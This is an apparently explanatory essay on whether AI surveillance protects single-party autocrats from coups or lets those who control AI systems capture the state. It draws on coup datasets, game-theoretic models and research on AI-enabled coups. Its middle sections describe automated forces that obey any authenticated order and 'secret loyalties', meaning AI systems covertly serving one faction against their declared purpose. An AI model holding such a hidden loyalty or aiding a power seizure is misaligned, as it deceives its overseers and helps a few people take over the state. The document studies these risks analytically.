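# Does Advanced AI Protect Single-Party Autocrats from Coups or Make Their Regimes Easier to Capture?

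## Single-party rule, coups and the two arguments about AI

A single-party autocracy is a regime in which one party monopolises power and its leading bodies choose the ruler and can, in principle, remove him. China, Vietnam and Cuba have such regimes today, and the Soviet Union had one for most of its history. The political scientist Svolik calls the threat to rulers from the population the problem of authoritarian control, and the threat from their own colleagues the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects both threats, but its effect on the second is harder to predict. It may make a ruler almost impossible to remove by letting him watch everyone who might move against him, but it may also allow the few people who run the AI systems to take the state from him.

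### Who holds power, and why the ruler needs them

The ruler usually heads a small party committee, often called the politburo, which a larger central committee formally elects. This party leadership sets policy and decides who gets which post. The army has the heavy weapons. The police keep order in the streets, and the secret police look for disloyalty, including in the army and the party. These bodies usually overlap. For example, the head of a security ministry may also sit in the politburo.

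A ruler needs other people to command the garrison in the capital, read the informers' reports and carry out the arrests. The people whose support he needs to stay in office are his ruling coalition, and they want something in return. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) distinguish between two things he may give them. One is spoils, such as salaries, houses and contracts, and the other is a shift of power that makes it harder for him to take the spoils back. They argue that a ruler who gives only spoils has bought support without sharing power, and can stop paying when he likes. Their example of real sharing is appointing a separate minister of defence, who deals directly with the officers who command troops. The ruler then has more reason to keep his promises to the minister, but the same contacts would let the minister overthrow him. Meng and her co-authors therefore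 consider the overall effect of power sharing on a ruler's survival ambiguous.

A ruling party can make the bargain between a ruler and his allies safer for both. According to *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, the ruler's promises are believable when the party controls access to political positions and its members expect it to last. An official who counts on promotion in five years has a reason to wait for it, which gives the ruler some protection against conspiracies. Boix and Svolik (2009) add that regular meetings of politburos and councils let the ruler and his allies see more of what the others are doing, which makes the coalition more stable. But they argue that these institutions work only while the allies could credibly rebel, and that rulers abandon them once the balance of power inside the coalition shifts markedly. If AI took away the allies' ability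 to rebel, a ruler would have less reason to consult them, and power would shift from party bodies to the ruler himself, a process called personalisation.

Parties also differ in how much they constrain rulers. Meng and colleagues report that a party founded before the regime took power typically has its own base of support, whereas a party created by a sitting president is usually under his control. Rulers whose parties have the same formal committees can therefore face very different risks.

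The elite can replace a ruler lawfully, by a vote of a party body, or by a coup, which is an illegal attempt by people inside the state to remove him by force or the threat of force. Insider removal covers both routes, provided that the regime survives. Capture occurs when a faction gains effective control of the state while the ruler keeps his title and office, so it would not appear in a count of fallen rulers.

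### How a coup works

Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move against the chief executive by the military or other elites within the state. Many researchers use this definition. It excludes mass uprisings and foreign invasions, as well as plots and rumours, partly because governments have reasons to invent plots and rumours. It does not require bloodshed, and most coups involve little.

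The political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing", as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him. Officers do not want to fire on their own army, and they very much do not want to end up on the losing side, so they try to work out who will win and join that side. This would help explain the absence of bloodshed. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 with long interviews in Ghana, rejected two other views of coups. One treats a coup as a small battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and the other as a violent election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

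An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an officer loses 9 units if he joins a coup that fails (prison or worse), 3 if he stands by a ruler who falls (his career), and nothing if he is on the winning side. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. His expected loss is 9(1 − *p*) if he joins and 3*p* if he stays loyal, so he joins when *p* is above 0.75. In general, the threshold is *F*/(*F* + *S*), where *F* is the loss from joining a failed coup and *S* is the loss from resisting a successful one. An officer who detests the ruler therefore stays loyal if he puts the chance of success at 50 per cent, while one who admires the ruler joins the coup if he puts it at 80 per cent. His opinion of the government hardly affects the decision, because his choice will seldom decide the outcome of the coup but will affect his own punishment.

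Every officer is making the same estimate about the others, so their beliefs can be self-fulfilling. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that the situation has several stable equilibria. Soldiers may dislike the regime and still obey it, because each expects the rest to enforce its orders. Plotters have to change that expectation. Davidson argues that a tenth of the army can sometimes do this even when the majority prefers the old ruler, if those in the majority do not know they are the majority and think it dangerous to ask.

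This is why communications and visible support matter so much in the first hours. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that a coup "has to appear to be inevitable". Control of the main broadcaster helps because a broadcast gives everyone the same message and lets them know that others have heard it, which game theorists call common knowledge. A rumour passed from phone to phone may reach just as many people without creating common knowledge. Well-known faces on the screen also help, since a general who shows himself has staked his life on success. Buildings with no tactical value can matter as symbols. High rank is an advantage because senior generals have the connections to convince others that the matter is already settled. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist, observes in a passage that opens The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* that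 plotters who have coordinated extensively beforehand may simply announce that they are in charge.

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts Singh's view that coordination is central to coups, but objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that the sample leaves out the coups of interwar Europe and East Asia. In some of those, he argues, ideology shaped what officers thought their colleagues would do, and nobody expected soldiers to follow plotters against a leader they revered. He also doubts that anyone can still monopolise information in a country with many television stations and the internet. His point about ideology is consistent with the coordination account, because belief in a leader's right to rule is itself a reason to expect others to stay loyal. In a single-party state, the party's endorsement may therefore matter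 as much as control of broadcasting. His point about media applies less to states that censor heavily and can switch off networks, as single-party states often can.

### Coup-proofing before AI

Rulers have long used coup-proofing, meaning measures that make coups harder to organise or less likely to succeed. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, lists the main measures used by Middle Eastern regimes, including trusted kin or co-religionists in critical posts, an armed force parallel to the regular army, and several security agencies with overlapping duties that watch the army and one another. De Bruin studied parallel forces across countries and in 16 cases. According to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d’État*, she found that they make coup attempts less likely to succeed, chiefly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. Communist states in particular placed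 political officers, or commissars, inside army units to report on disloyalty. Rulers also rotate commanders so that no general leads the same troops long enough to win their personal loyalty, and they pay informers so that plotters cannot know who will report them. The harshest measure is the purge, the removal of members of the elite by dismissal, arrest or killing. Purges can be hard to distinguish from routine management, and Baturo and Olar warn that researchers often lump them together with ordinary reshuffles, although much elite politics in autocracies is mundane and peaceful.

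Methods that prevent coup attempts don't necessarily help to defeat one under way. Matthews (2022), in *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, tested the effect of political officers in dictatorships from 1950 to 2010 and found strong evidence that they prevent coup attempts, but not that they help to defeat attempts already in motion. He explains that they are scattered among the units and report upwards, so they hear a great deal but can do little once the shooting starts. Rival forces have the arms to fight back but know less about what officers say in the barracks. All these methods also have drawbacks for the ruler. Quinlivan notes that Iraq and Syria accepted serious limits on what their armies could do in war. Every method also relies on additional people whom the ruler must trust.

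### The two arguments

The monitoring argument is that AI surveillance and automated enforcement let a ruler stop every plot early. The strongest version of the argument is that a plot has to grow from a few people to enough to succeed, through contact between officials who have good reason to distrust each other. These contacts leave traces in calls, journeys, payments and changes of routine. Human agents can follow only some of the elite some of the time, but AI systems could follow all of them continuously and compare the traces. The ruler can then act while the plotters are still few, and if machines carry out the arrest, no sympathetic colonel can delay it. Officials who know this will not approach others about a plot, so nobody's *p* in the arithmetic above ever gets near the threshold.

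According to the concentration argument, putting coercion into a few AI systems lets a small group around their controllers seize power. Controllers are the people who can direct, alter or switch off those systems. In a human army, anyone who wants to take power needs many others to obey, or at least to stand aside, and each of them can refuse, stall or reveal the plot. The minimum group, the smallest number of people whose cooperation a seizure needs, is therefore fairly large. It could shrink to a handful once machines do the work of soldiers and police. Davidson and two co-authors describe this possibility in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. An automated unit that executes any valid order has no *p*, because it doesn't estimate who will win, so the plotters don't have to persuade it.

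Command authentication is the technical check that an order to an automated force comes from someone entitled to give it. It does part of the job that an officer's judgement does today, so whoever can pass or change the check controls the force. Someone could also gain control less visibly through a secret loyalty, which is an AI system's concealed disposition to serve one person or group against its declared purpose. Both are examples of an old problem called praetorian risk, the danger that those who guard or serve a ruler use their position to control or replace him.

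Both arguments can be right. AI might make it hopeless for an ordinary general to conspire while giving a security chief in the same regime, who has access to the control systems, a chance to seize power that no predecessor had. Whether the ruler is safer overall depends on which change in risk is larger.

### Two levels of AI

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different kinds of AI in mind. Governments already use surveillance and analysis tools such as face recognition, automated reading of messages and software that ranks people by suspicion. These tools are part of digital repression, the use of internet controls, online monitoring and AI surveillance to keep political control. They give people information, but an analyst still decides whether to pass an alert to superiors, and police officers make the arrest. In Matthews's terms, the tools resemble political officers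 more than rival forces, because they are better suited to finding a plot than to fighting a coup.

Replacement systems would do the work of soldiers, police and officials. No state has yet handed most of its coercion to such systems, and a regime could do so only in part, for instance by automating its policing while human crews still operate the tanks. Davidson's account of the danger is mostly about replacement. In the AXRP interview, he points out that rulers today need the support of many different human helpers, and that a sufficiently capable AI could take the helpers' place. He also mentions a past military government that gave up power because too much of society would not cooperate. Automated substitutes might have let it stay in power.

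Each argument has a weak form that needs only today's tools and a strong form that needs machines to replace human forces. Better detection can already discourage plots, but it cannot prevent all of them while human officers can ignore an alert or join the people it names. Replacing those officers with machines would close that gap. Existing tools also give their operators a chance to influence what the ruler believes about his colleagues, which could be the first step towards capturing the regime. But five people could not occupy a capital without machines in place of troops, and enough of them to defeat or paralyse any remaining human forces. An assessment that combines the weak form of one argument with the strong form of the other will be misleading, so anyone judging a regime should first list which tasks its machines perform and which still need a person's consent.

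The next step is to choose which outcomes to count and find out how often they have happened without AI. Starting from those rates, an assessor can estimate how much monitoring would reduce ordinary plots and how much automated force would reduce the number of people needed to seize power, then combine the two estimates. The result will probably depend on a few things that outsiders know little about: who holds the command keys, what the engineers and suppliers could do, whether the ruler judges loyalty accurately, and how officials behave when they expect a purge. Statistical studies and the record of earlier security services can narrow some of these estimates, and new tests might narrow others. Until the estimates are narrower, an assessor can't determine which effect is stronger.

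## Which outcomes to count, and how often they happen

A regime can be coup-proof and still easy to capture, so an assessor who counts only coups may wrongly conclude that the ruler is safe. Suppose a security chief runs the only system that monitors the generals, the politburo and the ruler's own staff. He uses it to break up every plot in the army, so no general can organise a coup. But he also decides which reports the ruler sees and, through them, who gets promoted, so he has captured the state or could do so when he likes.

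### Six outcomes

Attempted and successful coups need separate counts, because a failed attempt can greatly change a regime even if the ruler stays in power. Zhu (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, follows the usual rule that a coup succeeds if it keeps the ruler out of power for more than seven days. In a successful reshuffling coup, insiders install a new ruler but keep the regime. A successful regime-change coup also brings down the regime and puts a different group in charge, so it doesn't count as insider removal.

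A party vote to remove the ruler is the lawful counterpart of a reshuffling coup. The Soviet Central Committee replaced Khrushchev this way in 1964. The two can be hard to distinguish. If the security service seals the building before the committee meets, the committee's members vote under threat of force, and a researcher has to decide whether the vote or the threat removed the ruler.

Assassination removes the ruler without necessarily giving the killers control of anything. It also needs far fewer people than a coup.

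In the fifth outcome, the ruler seizes extra power. Zhu's thesis on coups and autocoups defines an autocoup as a leader using extra-constitutional means to extend his time in office beyond the original limit. Zhu distinguishes this from an expansion of the leader's powers, partly because powers are harder to measure than dates. For example, President Fujimori dissolved Peru's congress in 1992, but Zhu dates his autocoup from the 1993 constitution, which let him seek a second term. The definition fits single-party regimes badly. A general secretary can take control of appointments from the politburo without extending his term, and some party leaders have no fixed term to extend. This makes the ruler safer and leaves the party much less able to remove him.

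Capture is the last outcome. Zhu notes that researchers would not code a leader's loss of power as a coup if he remained in office.

### How often rulers and regimes fall

The base rates depend on whether one counts rulers or regimes. In Svolik's data on dictators who served between 1946 and 2008, roughly two thirds lost power by non-constitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. Insiders therefore removed about 45 per cent of all the dictators.

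Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, count regimes instead. Coups ended roughly a third of the 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9 per cent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, while the share that fell to protests rose from 16 to 23 per cent. These figures understate the danger a ruler faces from his colleagues because they leave out reshuffling coups, which the regime survives. They are also shares of fallen regimes, not yearly risks, so the share for coups could shrink simply because other causes of collapse became more common. But coups did become rarer in absolute terms. Zhu's thesis describes a marked decline since the 1990s, which began well before governments had AI surveillance, so AI cannot explain why the decline started.

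About half of all coup attempts fail, according to Colpus, a dataset of coups since 1946 that Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin cite in *The Rush To Personalize*. They add that nearly three quarters of attempts occur in dictatorships. Zhu finds the same success rate in Powell and Thyne's data, where 245 of 491 attempts from 1950 to 2023 succeeded. Those data cover more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so there were about four attempts per hundred country-years.

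About half of recorded coup attempts succeed, but Zhu argues that these attempts are a selected sample because plotters act only when they think the odds are good. Any given group of officers therefore does not necessarily have an even chance. The evidence is that success rates are close to 50 per cent in every type of regime, although some types have far more attempts than others. If AI surveillance made plotting more dangerous, cautious plotters would drop out, and the few who still acted might succeed as often as before. The number of attempts is therefore a better measure than the success rate of whether AI has improved a ruler's defences.

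### Rates for single-party regimes

Zhu also breaks the attempts down by regime type. Power lies with a well-organised ruling party in a dominant-party regime, with one leader in a personalist regime, and with a group of officers in a military regime. The last column below is a rough calculation from Zhu's shares, using totals of 491 attempts and 12,000 country-years.

| Type of regime | Share of country-years | Share of coup attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years |
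|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-party | 22.6% | 16.7% | about 3 |
| Personalist | 13% | 23% | about 7 |
| Military | 5.6% | over 22% | about 16 |

The difference between dominant-party regimes and the other two remained when Zhu adjusted for economic performance, political violence and earlier coups. If half of the attempts succeed, a ruler in a dominant-party regime has about a 1.5 per cent chance of facing a successful coup each year. If that risk stays constant, it comes to roughly 14 per cent over ten years in office.

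Dominant-party regimes are a wider group than single-party autocracies. They include Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which held elections against other parties and had no coups. A rate for single-party regimes alone is harder to obtain. One could start with the five that Frantz and colleagues list as still in power in 2017, which are China, North Korea, Vietnam, Cuba and Laos. Counting from their founding dates, which run from 1948 to 1975, they had lasted a combined 300 years without a collapse. But this is a poor guide to risk because the sample includes only regimes that survived. It would also need to include the Soviet Union and the communist states of Eastern Europe. Nor does the 300-year total show how many rulers lost their posts while the party stayed in power.

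Three attempts per hundred years is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it is probably too high for an old party with its own base of support and too low for a party that the ruler built for himself.

### Coups since 2017

The data behind the 9 per cent figure end in 2017, and coups have since returned in parts of Africa. An Agence France-Presse list in Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* has ten successful coups between August 2020 and November 2025: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. Two later attempts failed. In December 2025, a dozen or so soldiers in Benin seized the national television station and held the two most senior army officers hostage. They were defeated after Nigeria and the West African regional bloc sent forces against them, according to Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*. allAfrica's *Niger's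 Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to the military government across the capital for several hours on 29 August 2026, before the defence ministry claimed to have regained control.

These events can't simply be added to the count by Frantz and her co-authors, because some of the coups overthrew elected presidents, others replaced one military ruler with another, and the list covers only one continent. The list does show that coups still happen in countries where the government can monitor mobile phones and social media. It provides little evidence about single-party rule, since none of the ten cases involved the overthrow of a ruler chosen by the leading bodies of a monopoly party.

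### What the datasets leave out

Researchers built the main coup datasets for different purposes, and each has a gap that affects the question about AI. Powell and Thyne's dataset lists coup attempts and leaves out plots, and Colpus also lists attempts. Chin, Carter and Wright designed Colpus, which they describe in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (2021), to record who carried out each coup and what they wanted. This helps to separate coups that reshuffle the leadership from those that attack the whole regime.

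Archigos is a database of national leaders and how each gained and lost office. *Terrorism In Dictatorships* (Aksoy, Carter and Wright, 2015) points out that it does not record attempts to remove a leader. A ruler who has survived five coup attempts therefore looks the same in Archigos as one who has never faced any. But because Archigos tracks leaders rather than coups, it does record the change when a party committee votes a leader out.

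The fourth dataset, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, gives the start and end of each autocratic regime and is the source of the fall from a third to 9 per cent. Frantz and colleagues explain that it leaves out countries with very small populations and those where the state has lost control of most of its territory to civil conflict. The larger gap for single-party regimes is that it does not count a change of ruler as an ending if the regime survives, whether a committee or a military unit removed the ruler.

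Some researchers do try to count plots. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois divides its coup events into realised coups, unrealised coups and conspiracies, and its February 2026 version has 1,161 events in all. That is more than twice Zhu's total, although the centre's data also start five years earlier and include a wider range of actors, such as rebels. The number depends partly on how thoroughly the researchers search. In two recent updates, they added 66 events after reviewing cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 after examining Colpus.

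The Center for Systemic Peace sensibly lists coup plots separately from alleged coup plots, because outsiders often cannot check a government's claim to have uncovered one. Benin's government, for example, had claimed before the attempt of December 2025 to have uncovered a plot that involved a presidential hopeful. A single-party state that controls the press and the courts can also hide a real plot to avoid looking weak. The Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event, and there may be no sources if the security service stops a plot by sending three generals into early retirement.

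Quiet capture is even less visible. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* notes that the standard definition of a coup excludes actions that only partly challenge a ruler's authority. Zhu's autocoup data, which cover 1945 to 2023, include some hidden rulers, such as Vladimir Putin, who kept effective power as prime minister after Dmitry Medvedev became Russia's president in 2008. But Zhu counts such a case only if Archigos already lists the person behind the figurehead as the country's leader, and the category is for former office-holders who stay on through a proxy. It would exclude a security chief who has never held the top post but controls a sitting ruler.

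The events that would best test the two arguments about AI are mostly absent from the data. If the monitoring argument is right, AI will mainly stop plots before outsiders hear of them. If the concentration argument is right, the faction that controls the AI systems may have no reason to remove the ruler, since he is useful as a source of legitimate orders. Both effects would reduce the number of recorded coups, so a drop in that number alone would not show whether the ruler had become safer or had lost control.

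### From coups to assassination

A fall in the number of coups also needs careful interpretation because a ruler's enemies may have changed their method. PoliSciData's *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics* summarises evidence for this from *Reshaping the Threat Environment* (Chin, Escribà-Folch, Song and Wright, *Comparative Political Studies*, 2022), which covers autocracies between 1946 and 2010. Where the ruler has little personal power, elites use insider coups that change the leadership but keep the regime. As he gains power over them, changing only the leadership becomes harder, and they turn to regime-change coups. Where he is strongest, even a well-coordinated coup is too risky, and they rely increasingly on assassination.

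The sequence makes sense given how many people each method needs and what they can hope to keep. While the politburo still controls appointments, its members can replace the ruler and keep their own jobs. Once he has filled the ministries and the guards with people who would lose their posts under a successor, those people have reason to fight, so plotters must defeat them as well as the ruler. That takes more conspirators, any of whom might reveal the plot, whereas an assassin may be able to act alone.

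Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because threats to a ruler also lead him to take more power. Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries over the same period and found that rulers' personal power rose sharply after failed coups. They used a synthetic control method, which compares a regime that has had a failed coup with a weighted combination of similar regimes that have not. They found no comparable rise after failed assassination attempts or the outbreak of civil wars. They argue that the ruler learns from a failed coup which of his colleagues are disloyal, and that the rest are left less able to threaten him. A failed coup may therefore make later coups less likely and push the remaining opponents towards other methods.

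Libya went through much of this process. Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969 and at first ruled through a council of twelve officers. Timoneda and colleagues recount that after some of them tried to overthrow him in 1975, he cut the council to five members, abolished it in 1977, and put men from his tribe, and later his family, into sensitive army and security posts. He survived further coup attempts in 1980 and 1993. A list of coups would show that he defeated every challenge after 1969, but he lost power in a civil war in 2011, and his opponents killed him.

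We can only infer whether AI would cause the same shift, because the data stop in 2010 and measure personal power, not surveillance. But monitoring the elite would make it harder to recruit other people, which also seems to be what drives plotters away from coups in highly personalised regimes. They would be left with methods that need only one or two people with access to the ruler or to the systems that protect him. An assessor should therefore count assassinations as well as coups before concluding that a ruler has become safer, and should treat capture as a separate risk with no reliable historical rate.

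## How monitoring of the elite could stop plots

The monitoring argument depends on the ruler learning of a plot while it is still too small to succeed, and for that he first needs data on his officials.

### From data to arrest

A single-party state employs nearly everyone it most needs to watch, so it can require access to their records as a condition of the job. Data from office phones, official cars, building passes, travel approvals, bank accounts and property registers would together show whom an official meets, where he goes and what he spends. Security services have long collected much of this data, but separate offices usually held it.

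Software that combined these records could compare each official's behavior with his own past habits and with the behavior of others in similar posts. It could also look for new links between people whose jobs don't connect them. Suppose a deputy commander of the capital's garrison and a manager at state television start visiting the same house. One visit means little, but if the visits continue and one man's relatives begin moving money abroad, the system raises both men's scores and alerts an analyst once the scores pass a threshold.

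The ruler can then have the two men arrested, or transfer the officer to a distant province, where he no longer commands troops near the capital. Speed matters because the men have no forces to resist with while they are still only talking.

### Why officials would stop sounding each other out

Monitoring may prevent more plots by deterring officials than by catching them. Suppose a plotter has to approach ten colleagues, and each approach carries an independent 5 per cent risk of exposure (the numbers are invented). His chance of approaching all ten without being exposed is about 60 per cent. If monitoring raises the risk to 20 per cent per approach, his chance falls to about 11 per cent. To keep it near 60 per cent, he could approach only two people, which would be too few for most coups, though not for an assassination.

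The colleague a plotter approaches also has more to fear. He may suspect that the approach is a test of his loyalty. If he believes the system has recorded the meeting, staying silent could lead to his own arrest, so he has a reason to report even a plot he sympathises with.

Monitoring can deter plots as long as officials believe it works this well. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that rulers gain much of their control from a "panopticon bluff", in which people obey because they overestimate what the state can see. They expect the bluff to weaken when people see the system fail. Senior officials in the surveillance agency would never have believed the bluff, because they know what their system misses. Monitoring may therefore deter them much less than it deters an ordinary general.

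### The threat that restrains a ruler

If officials are afraid to talk to each other, they also find it harder to stop the ruler from taking their power. Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that a dictator has the desire and the opportunity to gain power at his allies' expense, and that no independent authority can make him keep his promises. His allies can deter him effectively only by threatening to replace him, and they can carry out that threat only if they notice what he is doing and act together.

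*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik 2009) models this mathematically. A government needs the support of people who together hold some majority of the power in the country, say 60 per cent. A ruler who holds 20 per cent recruits allies with another 40 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent with outsiders. A rival coalition also needs 60 per cent, so even with every outsider on its side, it must win over allies who hold 20 per cent, half of the allies' combined power. If the ruler's own share rises to 35 per cent, he needs allies with only 25 per cent, and the rivals must win over four fifths of that power. Once his share passes 40 per cent, everyone else together holds too little to replace him.

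In general, the fraction of allies who must rebel is *f* = (2*k* − 1)/(*k* − *l*), where *k* is the majority a government needs and *l* is the ruler's own share.

Each ally then decides whether to join a challenger. Let *b* be the benefit he gets from the ruler while the ruler stays in power, and *r* the punishment for joining a rebellion that fails. Allies have to discuss alternatives to the ruler in secret, so each has only his own slightly inaccurate estimate of the challenger's offer. In the model, an ally who is exactly undecided considers every level of support for the rebellion equally likely, so he puts the chance of failure at *f*, the share of allies who have to rebel for it to succeed. Staying loyal is worth *fb* to him, and joining is worth the challenger's offer minus *fr*. An ally therefore joins only if the offer seems to exceed *f*(*b* + *r*). With *b* = 4 and *r* = 6, the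 offer must exceed 5 when half the allies have to rebel, and 8 when four fifths have to.

The allies also need to know whether the ruler has cheated them. In the model, only he can see how much money the government has to share, so he can claim it was a bad year and keep the money. Without a way to check, the allies must be ready to rebel whenever he reports a bad year, even if he is telling the truth. Committees that review spending and revenue remove much of this suspicion, which makes power-sharing possible where it would otherwise break down.

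### How one-sided surveillance favours personalisation

AI monitoring could change several parts of this model in the ruler's favour. It would help him identify everyone who had joined a failed rebellion, which in effect raises *r*. If *r* rises from 6 to 10 and a rebellion still needs half the allies, the challenger's offer must exceed 7 instead of 5. Alternatively, the ruler could cut his allies' benefits from 4 to nothing and be as safe as before, because punishment and benefits are substitutes in the model. If the system replaced informers who reported to individual ministers, it would also move power from the ministers to the ruler, so a rebellion would need a larger fraction of the allies.

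The effect on committees may matter more. Regular politburo meetings let the ruler and his colleagues observe each other. Surveillance that reports only to the ruler lets him observe them without being observed himself, so he has less reason to hold meetings. He can also act against his colleagues one at a time. Each would know how the ruler had treated him, but might not learn how the others had been treated until it was too late.

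The Soviet Politburo went through a similar change without AI. Until the purges of 1936–38, Boix and Svolik write, its members generally followed formal rules on agendas and decisions, which helped them notice when a leader tried to get round the rules. By then, Stalin was too powerful for his colleagues to unseat. The formal rules stayed much the same, but he took the main decisions with four to eight others he chose, often late at night and without records. The process partly reversed when his health declined. Between 1950 and 1952 the others met without him about 40 times a year, with clear rules on membership and procedure, and these became a basis for collective leadership after his death.

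In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), Svolik explains why some dictators last much longer than others by distinguishing contested autocracies, where the ruler's allies can still threaten the ruler, from established ones, where they cannot. He expects established autocrats to be rare because a ruler usually has to succeed in several power grabs, any of which could provoke a rebellion. However, the allies hesitate each time because they are unsure a rebellion would work. Surveillance would make them less sure, so one would expect more rulers to reach the established stage, although nobody has yet tested this with data on monitoring of elites.

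A ruler can also weaken his old allies by recruiting new ones. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) suggests that AI may help with this in China, where one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees the sector. If the people who grow rich and influential through AI owe their success to the leader, they could become an alternative base of support. Kaire says we do not yet know to what extent this is happening.

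But a partial shift of power toward the ruler might make him less safe. Boix and Svolik's model predicts frequent changes of leader when a ruler is strong enough to stop sharing power but still weak enough for a rebellion to succeed. His allies then support him only until a more attractive challenger appears. Moderately good surveillance could put a ruler in that position if it made him confident enough to cheat his allies but not able to stop them from rebelling.

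Much also depends on who receives the data. If a party commission could use the same system to check the ruler's appointments and spending, the allies could more easily detect a power grab. But a ruler strong enough to refuse such checks would have little reason to accept them.

### Why a strong coalition may still not resist

Allies who notice a power grab and are strong enough to stop it may still do nothing. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026), an article in *Rationality and Society*, addresses why coalitions able to resist a dictator may fail to do so. One possible explanation is free riding. If a few politburo members block the ruler's attempt to take over appointments, even the members who said nothing keep their influence. Only those who spoke up risk the ruler's anger, so each member would prefer that others speak up.

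This problem can get worse as a coalition grows, because each member has less reason to act even though the group has more power in total. Suppose each member gains 10 units if the group stops the ruler, and loses 2 by taking part, whether or not the group succeeds. The group succeeds only if a majority takes part, and each member thinks every colleague is as likely to resist as not. In a coalition of five, a member's participation decides the outcome if exactly two of the other four resist, which has a probability of 37.5 per cent. His expected gain from taking part is therefore 3.75, more than the 2 he would lose. In a coalition of 25, the chance that he is decisive is about 16 per cent, and his expected gain of 1.6 is less than the 2 he would lose.

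AI monitoring would make free riding more likely if it gave people more to lose by objecting. If each objector stood to lose 4 units, members of the five-person coalition would stay silent too. Free riding is less of a problem for an outright coup, because those who join can expect posts from the new ruler and those who stand aside may lose theirs. It therefore mainly helps a ruler who takes power in small steps, none of which seems worth a coup.

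Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that a lack of cohesion can also deprive the elite of influence over a dictator, even when he shares power widely. A large committee whose members distrust one another may be as easy to manage as a small one. An assessor should therefore find out both how many members a committee has and whether they have ever acted together against a ruler's wishes.

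### The calibration dilemma

All this assumes that the system can tell plotters from loyal officials. It can only estimate probabilities, so someone has to decide how suspicious a person must look before he triggers an alert. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. In the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, Anastasopoulos says that authoritarian leaders "have to choose between two kinds of failure". The lower the threshold, the fewer plotters the system misses, but the more innocent people it flags. Better software would reduce these errors, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it could not remove the trade-off.

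The dilemma is worst when real threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are threats. It would find nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The security service could ignore the alerts, which would make the system useless, or follow them all up and alienate the public. It could also have a person check every case before anyone acts, but the alerts would pile up and the service would lose much of the speed that made automation attractive.

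Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's health codes during the covid pandemic, which restricted people's movements according to a coloured status on their phones. The system put some people in quarantine by mistake. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. After wider protests that November, the government abruptly relaxed its covid controls. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as part of a cycle of tightening and loosening that they call threshold whiplash. The episode is good evidence that false alarms can harm a government politically when they affect millions of people. It is much weaker evidence about a system that watches a few thousand officials, who are easier to check individually and are unlikely to protest in the street.

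A ruler faces a similar choice even without software. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) starts from Ronald Wintrobe's idea that repression can make an autocrat less secure by hiding discontent from him. In the paper's model, when a regime is so repressive that nobody knows how popular the ruler is, he can either mobilise his forces against a threat that may not exist or hold back and risk that it does. Applied to the elite, Wintrobe's idea implies that officials who fear surveillance may keep their complaints to themselves, leaving the ruler less able to tell which of them are unhappy.

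### False alarms among 3,000 officials

The false-alarm problem is much smaller when a regime monitors only its elite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it monitors 3,000 senior officials, six of whom are plotting, and that its system detects 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The system would flag about five plotters (0.9 × 6 = 5.4) and 30 innocent officials (0.01 × 2,994 = 29.9). The table compares these results with those at a higher and a lower alert threshold.

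| Alert threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Plotters flagged | Innocents flagged | Plotters as share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | about 5 | 30 | 15% |
| Low | 98% | 5% | about 6 | 150 | 4% |

A security service can investigate 35 people by hand. Its officers could question drivers and secretaries, check whether a suspicious payment was for a daughter's wedding, and watch the rest for a few weeks. Anastasopoulos and Lian's objection is therefore much weaker for elites than for whole populations, but it applies in full if the ruler skips the investigation. Punishing all 35 would mean punishing 30 loyal officials and, in an average case, still missing one plotter. Officials who expect arrest whatever they do may also decide that a coup is safer.

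The ruler may not need a 90 per cent detection rate, because investigators can often break up a plot by finding one member who will talk. At the high threshold, the system raises only three false alarms and has a 50 per cent chance of flagging each plotter. If those chances are independent, it flags at least one of the six 98 per cent of the time, which is a strong point in favour of the monitoring argument. But the chances are probably not independent, because plotters who take the same precautions will tend to escape detection together.

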